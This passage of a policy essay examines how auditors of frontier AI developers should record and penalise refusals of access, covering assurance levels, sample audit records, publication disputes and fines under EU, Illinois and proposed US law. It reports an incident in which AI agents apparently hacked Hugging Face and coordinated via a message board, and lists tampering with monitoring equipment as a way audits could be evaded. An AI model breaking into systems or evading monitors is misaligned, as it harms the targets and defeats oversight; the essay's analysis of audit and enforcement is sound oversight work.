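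A better argument for a harsher rule is that an AI developer might lose nothing if its auditor gives no opinion, whereas a disclaimer hurts a listed company because investors expect a clean opinion on its accounts. This difference could justify harsher consequences for refusals, but it gives the auditor no evidence about what is in the log.

### Lowering the level of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how confident an auditor is in its conclusions:

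| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to one system and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; differences between the documents and what staff do |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
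| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody yet knows about |

"Frontier AI Auditing" (January 2026) recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) for frontier AI generally, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. It describes only AAL-1 as achievable at the time of publication, predicts that AAL-2 will be achievable by the middle of 2026, and says that AAL-3 and AAL-4 need more research.

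The proposal would require a report to state its assurance level and any denial of access, but it includes no rule for how a denial should affect the level. The simplest rule is that an auditor should claim only the level its actual access supports, even if it planned for a higher one.

One of their sample conclusions for an AAL-2 audit is that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". Suppose the developer withholds the approval records for that release, and a manager tells the auditor that everyone signed. The auditor is then relying on the company's word, as in an AAL-1 audit, so it should claim only AAL-1 for this conclusion and write that a manager said the staff had followed the procedure.

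Some refusals should lower the level of the whole audit. At AAL-2, the auditor assumes that its samples are representative and that the developer isn't actively deceiving it. A developer that withholds a log for a specific, checkable reason, and offers another way to answer the question, gives the auditor little cause to doubt either assumption. If the developer deletes the log after the auditor asks for it, the auditor can no longer assume good faith in any part of the audit. An AAL-3 audit is even easier to undermine, because the auditor must have authority to examine any area of concern, and a single unjustified refusal shows that it doesn't.

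An audit report should give both the planned assurance level and the level reached, and explain any difference. A lower level means readers can be less confident in the audit's conclusions, not that the developer's systems are less safe. If the report gives only the level reached, such as "AAL-1", readers can't tell whether the auditor planned a short audit or the developer cut a longer one short.

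### What the record should contain

The table below shows how an auditor in a fictional 2028 Illinois audit might record the refusal of the March log, beside a version that would mislead readers.

| Item | Accurate entry | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Request | We asked for the complete alert log for March 2028. | We asked for a range of monitoring records. |
| Access right | The Illinois Act entitles us to materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer accepts that this covers the log. | (Omitted) |
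| Date | We asked on 5 June. The developer refused on 12 June and again on 19 June. | We discussed the records in June. |
| Person refusing | The general counsel, with the board's support | The developer's team |
| Stated reason | Of the log's 3,000 entries, 40 describe an unrepaired flaw in the developer's network. | Security |
| Alternatives offered | We offered to accept the log without the 40 entries, or to read it on site without copying it. The developer declined both and offered a slide presentation. | The developer offered an alternative briefing. |
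| What we saw instead | The logs for the other months; the contractor's count of 212 serious alerts in March; two employees, who told us that staff had reviewed them all | Extensive logs, contractor data and staff interviews |
| Conclusions affected | We could not verify that staff reviewed serious alerts within a day in March. We make no finding on whether they did. | Except for this limitation, we found no evidence that staff missed any alerts. |
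| Developer's reply | The developer says that it will provide the log once it has repaired the flaw, which it expects to do in September. | The developer is committed to working openly with auditors. |

Nothing in the misleading version is false, but a reader would probably think the auditor had checked March. An auditor can also mislead readers in the other direction by writing that the developer "concealed evidence that staff ignored alerts", when nobody outside the company knows what the log contains.

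The auditor should record the name or position of the person who refused, because a storage engineer may have misunderstood the request, while a general counsel with the board's support is giving the company's decision. The auditor should write this record on the day of the refusal and send the developer a copy, so that the developer can point out any factual mistakes early.

AS 3105 bars auditors from writing "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit", because the exception should cover what the limitation might have hidden. For the March log, the auditor should write "except for any late reviews that the March log might have shown". The standard also bars "subject to" as too weak.

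AS 3105 goes further when an auditor disclaims an opinion. It prohibits the report from listing the procedures the auditor carried out, because a long list might overshadow the disclaimer. It also prohibits the report from approving individual parts of the accounts. AI auditors shouldn't copy the first rule completely, since readers need to know what the auditors saw. But they can describe the missing evidence first, then explain which question each piece of other evidence helped to answer. If a developer provided January's logs but withheld those for the other eleven months, a paragraph praising its work in January would mislead readers.

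An AI auditor should also record some refusals that a financial auditor could leave out of its opinion. If the contractor supplies a full copy of the March log, no scope limitation remains, but readers should still know about the access breach.

Brundage and colleagues recommend letting the developer correct factual errors in a draft and, where appropriate, including its reply in the final record. The reply should not replace the auditor's description of what happened. AS 3105 applies the same principle to company accounts, where the auditor must describe the limits of the audit and can't leave this to a client's note.

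### How METR and Redwood described their access

The best public example of AI evaluators describing their own access is in the report on the Hugging Face incident by two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research. The 91-page report was published on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

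METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how the planned two days became six. On the first visit, at the end of July, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. In their report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back again and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had found by searching for agents that had used the main message board. The researchers already had some of these transcripts.

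On the last visit, the researchers corrected at least one misunderstanding. They had thought "PHASEONE", a term that appeared often in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that had organised much of the work.

They also checked how complete the new data was by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. This was a good test, though OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

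OpenAI had invited the researchers and gave them more data when they asked, so none of this was a refusal. Writing down the gaps seems to have persuaded OpenAI to fill them, which is also what the first step in ISA 705 is meant to do. The researchers reported the remaining gap just as clearly: they couldn't query the main model in the attack. They also recorded OpenAI's explanation that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

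The investigation doesn't fit a single assurance level. It was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, but the transcripts and the conversations with nine OpenAI researchers were closer to what an AAL-2 audit includes.

METR is less able to show readers what changed during editing. OpenAI had agreed to let the researchers describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. It limited them to 30 direct quotations of the models' reasoning, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

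In a footnote, they explained that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. That concern "impacted judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that OpenAI had broad editorial control over *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* and could remove whatever it didn't like. Formally, OpenAI could remove only non-public information, but almost everything the researchers learned in its offices was non-public. The opening statement protects readers better than that limit does, because METR would have had to change the statement if OpenAI had removed something important without acknowledging the removal. The statement doesn't cover changes of tone, which readers can't judge without seeing the earlier drafts.

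### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". The next month Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies still wanted strict editorial control as of 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one person.

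The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside more than one company at a time.

Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

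The sources were anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story. A new evaluator that needs the company's approval to publish can't promise readers that it would have reported a refusal. Requiring approval may be a sensible precaution against leaks by an inexperienced firm, but a right to remove specific secrets would serve that purpose without giving Anthropic control of the conclusions.

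Neither reply, as Reuters reported them, settles whether an evaluator may publish that the company refused a request. Reuters saw one contract that could bar a firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A developer could argue that the request, the refusal and the reasons for it are all confidential. Evaluators can prevent this argument by agreeing with the developer in advance, as METR did, that they may describe their access. The agreement should cover individual refusals as well as the general terms of access.

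In September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter, calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, had signed it by the time of the Reuters report. Of these conditions, protection from retaliation matters most to an evaluator whose request has just been refused.

The AI Evaluator Forum recommends baseline standards for contracts between evaluators and developers. Its AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. Their paper also cites AEF-1 to support the principles that payment should not depend on the results and that evaluators should choose their own methods. These rules help readers judge a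 report's author, but are less useful for finding out what the evaluator asked for and didn't get, unless the contract also requires a record of that.

### What Illinois requires in a report

From 2028, according to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois Act will require an auditor's report to describe and explain any material deviations from the Act and recommend improvements. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and "the nature of the information reviewed", assess the developer's internal controls, name the people involved, and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.

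The list has no separate item for information that the auditor asked for and didn't receive. If the refusal of the March log broke the Act, an auditor could record it as a material deviation. But DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the audit more narrowly, as a check of compliance with the section on safety frameworks. On that reading, the auditor is less clearly required to list an access breach. The auditor should still explain the refusal when describing its methods, because a description of the information reviewed is misleading if it leaves out an important gap.

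Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report. It may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. State officials also receive a redacted copy. DLA Piper found no explicit right for them to see the original, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

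Under these rules, the developer in the fictional example could reasonably black out a description of the flaw in its network, but would find it much harder to justify blacking out the date of the refusal or the fact that the auditor couldn't verify what happened in March. The auditor should put these facts in a separate paragraph that contains no secrets, so that an improper redaction is more obvious.

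### The cost of reporting a refusal

An evaluator who reports a refusal may not be invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's footnote is unusually direct evidence that this affects what evaluators write. OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR valued at about $400,000. The pressure METR described came from wanting developers to keep giving outsiders access, so changing who pays evaluators would not remove it.

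METR's concern was partly for the public. As long as access is voluntary, a harsh report could lead other developers to investigate their next incident alone, and the public would learn less. But readers can't tell how much an evaluator has softened its report for this reason.

Unreported refusals also make every other report less informative. In the earlier example with 1,000 developers, 240 refused to hand over a log, including 60 of the 100 violators. If auditors report every refusal, the 760 developers with no reported refusal each have about a 5% chance of being a violator. If auditors leave out half of the refusals, 880 developers have no reported refusal, although about one in seven of them did refuse, and the chance rises to 8%. Developers that cooperated then look worse because readers can't distinguish them from those whose refusals were left out.

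Mandatory disclosure is the easiest remedy. A law or contract could require every report to list the requests that the developer didn't fully meet, or to state that there were none. An auditor who filled in the list would be following a rule rather than choosing to embarrass its client, and a false "none" would be a specific lie that someone could later expose. A timid auditor could still write an entry like those in the misleading column, but requiring the nine items separately would make this harder, because items such as the date are hard to state vaguely.

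Reporting to a regulator would help when the details are secret. Under ISA 705, an auditor who withdraws because of a scope limitation may have a professional or legal duty to explain the withdrawal to regulators or the company's owners. Illinois could require AI auditors to send the state an unredacted record of each refusal. The public might still learn nothing, and the developer would probably guess who had reported it. The Act protects some employees from retaliation for reporting dangers, but Latham & Watkins describe it as covering employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents and don't mention outside auditors.

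If someone other than the developer appointed the auditor, the developer couldn't respond to a critical report by hiring a more lenient firm. The European Commission will choose its own experts under the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the developer to pay for AAL-3 audits. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would help start. The fund would make each assessor less dependent on a single company, but developers would still collectively choose their assessors if the Forum made the appointments.

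Independent appointment would take longer to arrange than a disclosure rule, partly because qualified evaluators are few, and many have worked for developers or own shares in them. It also wouldn't by itself give the auditor access. A developer that can't choose its auditor may refuse more often, so the appointing body would need a legal right of access as well as a list of auditors.

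## Whether a refusal should be penalised like other violations

A legal right of access is of little use if the penalty for violating it is small. A developer that ignored its alerts in March will compare the penalty for withholding the log with the penalty it can expect if an auditor reads it. Lawmakers have set the first penalty at very different levels relative to the second.

### Four treatments

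A law can make refusing an audit a lesser offence than breaking the underlying rule, or an equal one. It can also treat a developer that refuses as having broken the underlying rule, or suspend the developer's permission to operate until the auditor gets access. The table applies each treatment to the March log, with illustrative fines.

| Treatment | Finding on the record | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
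| Lesser offence | The developer withheld the log | A fine of up to 1% of turnover |
| Equal offence | The developer withheld the log | A fine of up to 3% of turnover, the same as for ignoring alerts |
| Deemed violation | The developer ignored its alerts | The penalty for ignoring alerts |
| Loss of permission | The auditor has not seen the log | The developer can't offer the model until the auditor sees the log |

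US law deems a drug adulterated if its maker refuses an FDA inspection, so the refusal is treated as if inspectors had found a violation. When the United States threatened to delist Chinese companies whose auditors it could not inspect, the penalty was losing permission to trade on American exchanges. UN Security Council Resolution 1441 came closer to making refusal an offence equal to the one under investigation, because Iraq could be in breach for failing to cooperate with inspectors even if they found no weapons.

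The fine may be the same whether the regulator treats a refusal as an equal offence or as a deemed violation, but the record will differ. Treating it as an equal offence lets the regulator impose the full fine while admitting that nobody knows whether staff read the alerts. If the regulator instead deems a violation to have occurred, customers and foreign regulators may later read that staff ignored the alerts, even though nobody has established this.

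### What a violator compares

Suppose the fine for ignoring alerts is 3% of annual turnover, and a violator that admits the auditor has a 70% chance of being caught. Admitting the auditor then costs it 2.1% of turnover on average, so it will refuse if the fine for refusing is only 1%. Any fine for refusing above 2.1% would lead it to let the auditor in, so that fine doesn't have to equal the 3% fine for ignoring alerts.

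A violator that refuses may still be caught by other means, for example if an employee talks. Let p be its chance of being caught if it admits the auditor, q its chance if it refuses, F the fine for the violation and R the fine for refusing. If the regulator punishes every refusal, and adds the other fine if the violation comes out later, the violator does better by admitting the auditor when:

R > (p − q) × F

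The fine for refusing has to exceed 1.5% of turnover if there is a 20% chance that the violation will be discovered anyway, but only 0.9% if the chance is 40%. Protecting whistleblowers, or requiring a contractor to keep a copy of the logs, can raise that chance and so allow a regulator to punish refusals less harshly.

Regulators don't punish every refusal. If they punish only half, a fine of 3% of turnover for refusing costs a violator 1.5% on average, and it will refuse if nobody else is likely to expose it. Discovery may also cost a violator much more than the fine, because customers leave, victims sue or a regulator withdraws the model. If those losses come to another 4% of turnover, admitting the auditor costs 4.9% on average, so even a refusal fine as large as the fine for the violation is too low. Refusing may drive away some customers too, which narrows the gap. A daily fine or a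 suspension works better than a single fine because the cost keeps rising until the developer gives access.

A compliant developer may still refuse an audit to protect its secrets. If a leak of its training methods would cost it 80% of a year's turnover, and it thinks an audit carries a 5% risk of a leak, it expects to lose 4% of turnover by admitting the auditor. It will pay a 3% fine instead. The regulator could raise the fine to 5%, but it would be better to arrange managed access. If that cuts the risk of a leak to 1%, the expected loss falls to 0.8%, and a 1% fine is enough to deter refusal.

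### How the penalty changes what a refusal signals

The table adds two fines to the earlier example of 1,000 developers, 100 of them violators. The responses to the fines are invented but plausible, and an audit again has a 70% chance of catching a violator. (The 40 violators that hand over the log even without a fine may not know that they broke the rule.)

| Fine for refusing | Violators that refuse | Compliant developers that refuse | Probability that a refusing developer is a violator | Violators that audits catch |
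|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 180 | 25% | 28 |
| 1% of turnover | 60 | 45 | 57% | 28 |
| 3% of turnover | 10 | 40 | 20% | 63 |

In this example, the 1% fine gets most of the compliant developers to open their logs, because they had been refusing out of habit or to save trouble. Violators still find it cheaper to refuse, so a refusal becomes much stronger evidence of a violation, but the audits catch no more violators. The 3% fine gets most violators to open their logs and more than doubles the number caught. The developers that still refuse are mainly those with valuable secrets, so a refusal is weaker evidence of a violation than it was without any fine, even though refusing costs more.

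This is a serious problem for a rule that deems refusal a violation. Such a rule would misclassify 40 of the 50 refusing developers in the last row as violators. The better it deters violators from refusing, the larger the share of the remaining refusals it misclassifies.

A heavy fine for refusing an audit may lead violators to hand over a doctored log instead. The penalty for false records should therefore be at least as high as the penalty for refusing, and probably higher, because a forgery, unlike a refusal, may never be noticed.

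### Lower fines for obstruction

European competition law treats obstruction as a lesser offence. Under Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for joining a cartel, but only up to 1% for refusing an inspection, breaking a seal or giving false information. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, caps fines at 6% for violations and 1% for obstruction.

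Actual fines can be much lower than the ceilings. In 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million, about 0.15% of its turnover, because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages with a competitor during an inspection. The fine would have been twice as large if the company had not cooperated afterwards.

The low fine for obstruction does little harm because the Commission has other ways to get the evidence. By the calculation above, a cartel member with a 70% chance of a 10% fine should prefer to pay 1% to keep inspectors out, but obstruction usually doesn't keep them out. Inspectors can get help from the police and copy the files themselves, and the Commission can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company submits. Other members of the cartel may also confess in return for immunity.

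An AI regulator could copy a log in the same way, but testing a model is harder to do by force because it requires a working connection to the developer's computers and often the help of the engineers who run them. A fine of 1% would therefore be riskier for model access than for paper records.

### Equal punishment in sport

Under the 2021 World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete who refuses or evades a test without a compelling justification normally receives a four-year ban, the same as for deliberately taking a steroid. Refusal is a separate offence, and the Code doesn't treat the athlete as having taken anything. Refusing can bring a longer ban than a positive test, because the ban for some milder substances is normally two years unless the authorities prove that the athlete cheated on purpose.

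Sport has good reasons to penalise refusals strictly, but they apply only partly to AI. A drug may leave the body within days, so testers can't collect the same evidence next month. A urine sample also reveals no trade secrets, so an innocent athlete has few reasons to refuse. A stored log can still be inspected later, and it could reveal trade secrets. A drug test is more like an audit of a training run that has to be watched as it happens, or of a checkpoint that the developer is about to delete.

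### Fines under the AI Act

The AI Act treats refusals like other violations, at least on paper. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether the provider breaks the Act's rules, ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly or denies access to its model.

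A developer with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €200 million up to €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. The Commission will decide whether refusals and violations are fined equally in practice, and it has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of each offence. If it usually fined refusals a third as much as violations, a violator could again find it cheaper to refuse.

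Different rules apply to AI systems, the products built on models, when the AI Office supervises them. The Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, supervises systems whose maker also made the underlying model and systems built into very large online platforms. Under *Article 75c*, added by the 2026 amendments, an operator that defies a decision on access or inspection faces the Act's ordinary maximum fine, also 3% or €15 million. The maximum for supplying false information is lower, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 1% or €7.5 million. An operator of one of these systems could therefore be fined less for doctoring a log than for refusing access, when the fine for doctoring should be larger.

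The AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover on an operator that won't submit to an inspection. At that rate, the payments reach 3% of annual turnover after 219 days and keep growing. Article 101 mentions periodic payments but gives no separate power to impose them on model providers, so a provider that keeps refusing for a year may face only a larger fine under the same ceiling.

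The inspections resemble those in competition cases, as Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* observed of an earlier draft. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and if someone obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help the officials, with the police if necessary. These powers apply to AI systems, but to evaluate a model, the Commission relies on its power to request access and on the fine for denying it.

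### Penalties in Illinois

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the maximum penalty under the Illinois Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act. Their examples of violations include failing to have the audit done and failing to report a critical safety incident, but not denying the auditor access.

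An auditor denied the March log could reasonably argue that an audit without materials the Act entitles the auditor to see is not the audit the Act requires, so the penalties still apply. A developer could answer that it hired an auditor, received a report and published it. Until the Attorney General or a court settles the question, it is unclear whether refusing access in Illinois carries a fine. The Act creates no private right of action, according to LegiScan, so the auditor can't sue under it.

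Even if the penalties apply, a single refusal can hide many violations. Twenty separate violations could cost a developer up to $58 million, while withholding the log that proves them might count as one violation and cost $1 million. Setting the same maximum penalty for each violation therefore doesn't guarantee equal deterrence. A developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion would also worry more about its reputation than about a $1 million penalty, which is only 0.005% of that turnover.

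### The proposed federal law

The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July 2026, would require annual audits of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditor would be entitled to "timely access" to necessary records, staff and systems. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period would also need continuing assessments by an organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce.

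The bill would penalise denying an auditor access as heavily as breaking the developer's own safety framework. The penalty for either would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Suppose staff ignored alerts on all 31 days of March, and a court would impose the maximum of $31 million. If the auditor had a 70% chance of catching this, granting access would cost the developer about $22 million on average. Refusing, at the maximum of $1 million a day, would cost more after 22 days. A full year of refusal could cost $365 million, or 1.8% of turnover for a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion.

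The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the developer to comply, which may be more useful than the fine. The licensed assessors' reports would have to describe any material limitation on their access, which the Illinois list does not require. The assessors would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back news of its refusal.

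A developer would not lose its permission to operate for a refusal alone. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model only if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. If the developer had withheld evidence of such a danger, the Secretary would need another source, such as a whistleblower or an incident at another company.

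If Congress passed the bill, states could no longer enforce their own new obligations on audits of catastrophic AI risk. This would probably override the Illinois audit requirement, making it irrelevant whether the requirement's penalties cover denying an auditor access.

### Arguments over equal treatment

The main argument for equal penalties is that a lower penalty for refusing an audit lets a violator pay to keep its violations secret. A lower penalty is also unfair to a developer that opens its logs and pays 3% for what the auditor finds, while a competitor with the same record refuses, pays 1% and keeps its customers. Equal penalties also suit regulators that can't take the evidence themselves, as is often the case with AI models.

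The most obvious objection to penalising refusals like other violations is that the fine could be disproportionate. A developer that withholds a two-page log may have hidden nothing worse than a few late reviews, and a fine of €600 million would be absurd. Setting the same maximum fine doesn't require equal fines, but the regulator must still judge how serious the refusal was without knowing what the log contains. The best guide is the question the auditor was trying to answer. Withholding evidence about a possible theft of model weights should bring a larger fine than withholding evidence about a late form, whatever the records would have shown.

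Equal penalties could also punish good-faith disputes. A developer that sincerely believes its weights are outside the scope of an audit should not have to risk a fine of 3% of its turnover to object. The penalty should start only if the developer still refuses after someone with authority has rejected its objection. Until then, the developer has to keep the disputed material safe.

In 2018 the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang disputed the credentials of the people who had come to test him, and a guard used a hammer to break open the container holding his blood samples. The first arbitrators to ban him reasoned that he could have challenged the testers' credentials while leaving the intact samples with them. A Swiss court set their ruling aside over one arbitrator's apparent bias, but a second panel also banned him. An AI developer can't always hand over disputed material and argue afterwards, because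 a leak can't be undone, but it can leave a sealed copy with a neutral custodian instead.

A large fine would also let a careless or greedy auditor bully developers. It might threaten a company with a 3% fine, demand every internal message and call any hesitation obstruction. This is a strong objection to letting private auditors trigger penalties on their own, but a weaker one to letting a regulator penalise refusals like other violations. The regulator can narrow the request first, issue it as a formal decision and defend it in court.

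The last objection is that a developer could be fined twice if it refuses access to the log and a whistleblower later proves that staff ignored the alerts. Two fines can be fair, since the developer broke two duties. But if the regulator set the refusal fine at 3% to match the fine for the violation that the log might reveal, adding another 3% partly punishes the same thing again. The regulator could deduct one fine from the other and still give violators a reason to cooperate, because a violator that refuses would pay at least 3%, compared with an average of 2.1% if it lets the auditor in.

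The same maximum fine for refusal as for other violations seems right where the regulator can't get the evidence without the developer's help, provided that fines start low and rise with each day of refusal. A lower maximum is enough where inspectors can copy the records themselves. Deterrence doesn't justify treating a refusal as proof of the suspected violation, because an equal fine can deter just as well without a finding that may be false.

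### Safeguards before a penalty

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only for acting intentionally or negligently, so a developer that lost a log to an unforeseeable storage fault should not have to pay. The FRONTIER bill does not require intent or negligence for its ordinary fines, although a court could set a low amount.

Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and, under the July regulation, allow at least 21 days for a written reply. If the provider then asks for the documents mentioned in the findings, the regulation requires the Commission to supply them with secrets removed. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file under confidentiality terms. If the provider appeals, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so the provider risks a larger one.

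A provider that needs more time can ask for it, with reasons, before the deadline passes, and the Commission has to consider whether the delay would harm its investigation. A provider that needs ten days to clear visitors should therefore request the extension at once. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but for a continuing refusal the period starts only when the refusal ends, so a provider can't avoid a fine by refusing until the time runs out.

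Neither Article 101 nor the ordinary fine provisions in the FRONTIER bill give the developer a formal period to fix the problem and avoid the penalty. Such a period would suit a first refusal, since many are misunderstandings. But two weeks would also give a violator time to edit the log, so the regulator should order the developer to preserve its records on the first day. The AI Office already has a similar power over AI systems.

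When a case is too urgent to wait for this procedure, the Commission can order interim measures, even before it opens proceedings. These may include keeping a model off the market. The urgency must come from a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, based on evidence that would be sufficient if the provider had no answer to it.

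A refusal could help meet the second requirement. If the Commission has a dated decision requiring access and the provider let the deadline pass, there is a prima facie case that the provider broke a duty. The provider might argue that only a breach of the substantive rules counts as an infringement, because Article 101 lists denied access separately. The regulation does not settle the point. A refusal does not by itself show that anyone is in danger, so the Commission would need other evidence of that, such as a recent incident or earlier test results.

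The American bill has a similar emergency procedure. The Secretary of Commerce would normally have to give the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to cure before issuing a provisional order, but could skip these steps if the danger was too close to wait. The order would lapse after 45 days in most cases, and the Secretary would have to show at a hearing that adequate evidence supported it. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

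### When access was only promised

None of these penalties applies to a developer that breaks a purely voluntary promise, such as its commitment under the White House Accord. If OpenAI withholds material that its contract entitles Apollo to see, Apollo can claim breach of contract, but a small research group may not want to sue the company that gives it access.

Breaking a voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. Under the FRONTIER bill, a developer would have to comply with the safety framework it publishes, which must explain how it uses outsiders to assess its risks. If the framework promised METR the transcripts from every large training run, withholding them would break the law. In the EU, the Commission must take commitments in a code of practice into account when it sets a fine. American law also bars companies from deceiving customers, so a developer that advertises outside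 checks while blocking them could face action from consumer regulators.

Otherwise, the sanctions are practical. The evaluator can publish the refusal if its contract allows this, and a bank, insurer or government department can refuse to buy a model that no independent evaluator has tested. Large buyers could penalise refusals more heavily than most evaluators can, because they can write a right of access into their own contracts.

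### Enforcement so far

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably better because he represents providers in dealings with the AI Office.

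According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The talks were voluntary, but the companies must respond to a formal request.

The wording of the requests may have confused some providers. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a simple request creates no duty to answer, although a false answer can lead to a fine. For models, Article 101 does not distinguish simple requests from others, and allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. A provider that stayed silent because of the title would have made a fairly understandable mistake, and a reminder would be a better first response than a fine.

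*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that on 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Arab48 reported that a month later the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and noted that the requests do not establish any violation. By early December the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine or an interim measure against any model provider for withholding access or information. This is only weak evidence of good cooperation, because the Commission has had these powers for only four months.

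Other European laws have produced results sooner. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the answer completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The order's stated purpose was to protect those users, not to punish the reply, but its effect on DeepSeek was close to a loss of permission to operate.

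In December 2025 the Commission fined X, a social network that belonged to the AI developer xAI, €120 million under the Digital Services Act. One of its three findings was that X had not given researchers access to public data. The Act makes this access a substantive duty of large platforms, so the 6% ceiling on fines applied instead of the 1% ceiling for obstructing an investigation. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission opened another case against X in January 2026 over its Grok chatbot. That case concerns sexualised images and possible child abuse material, not withheld evidence.
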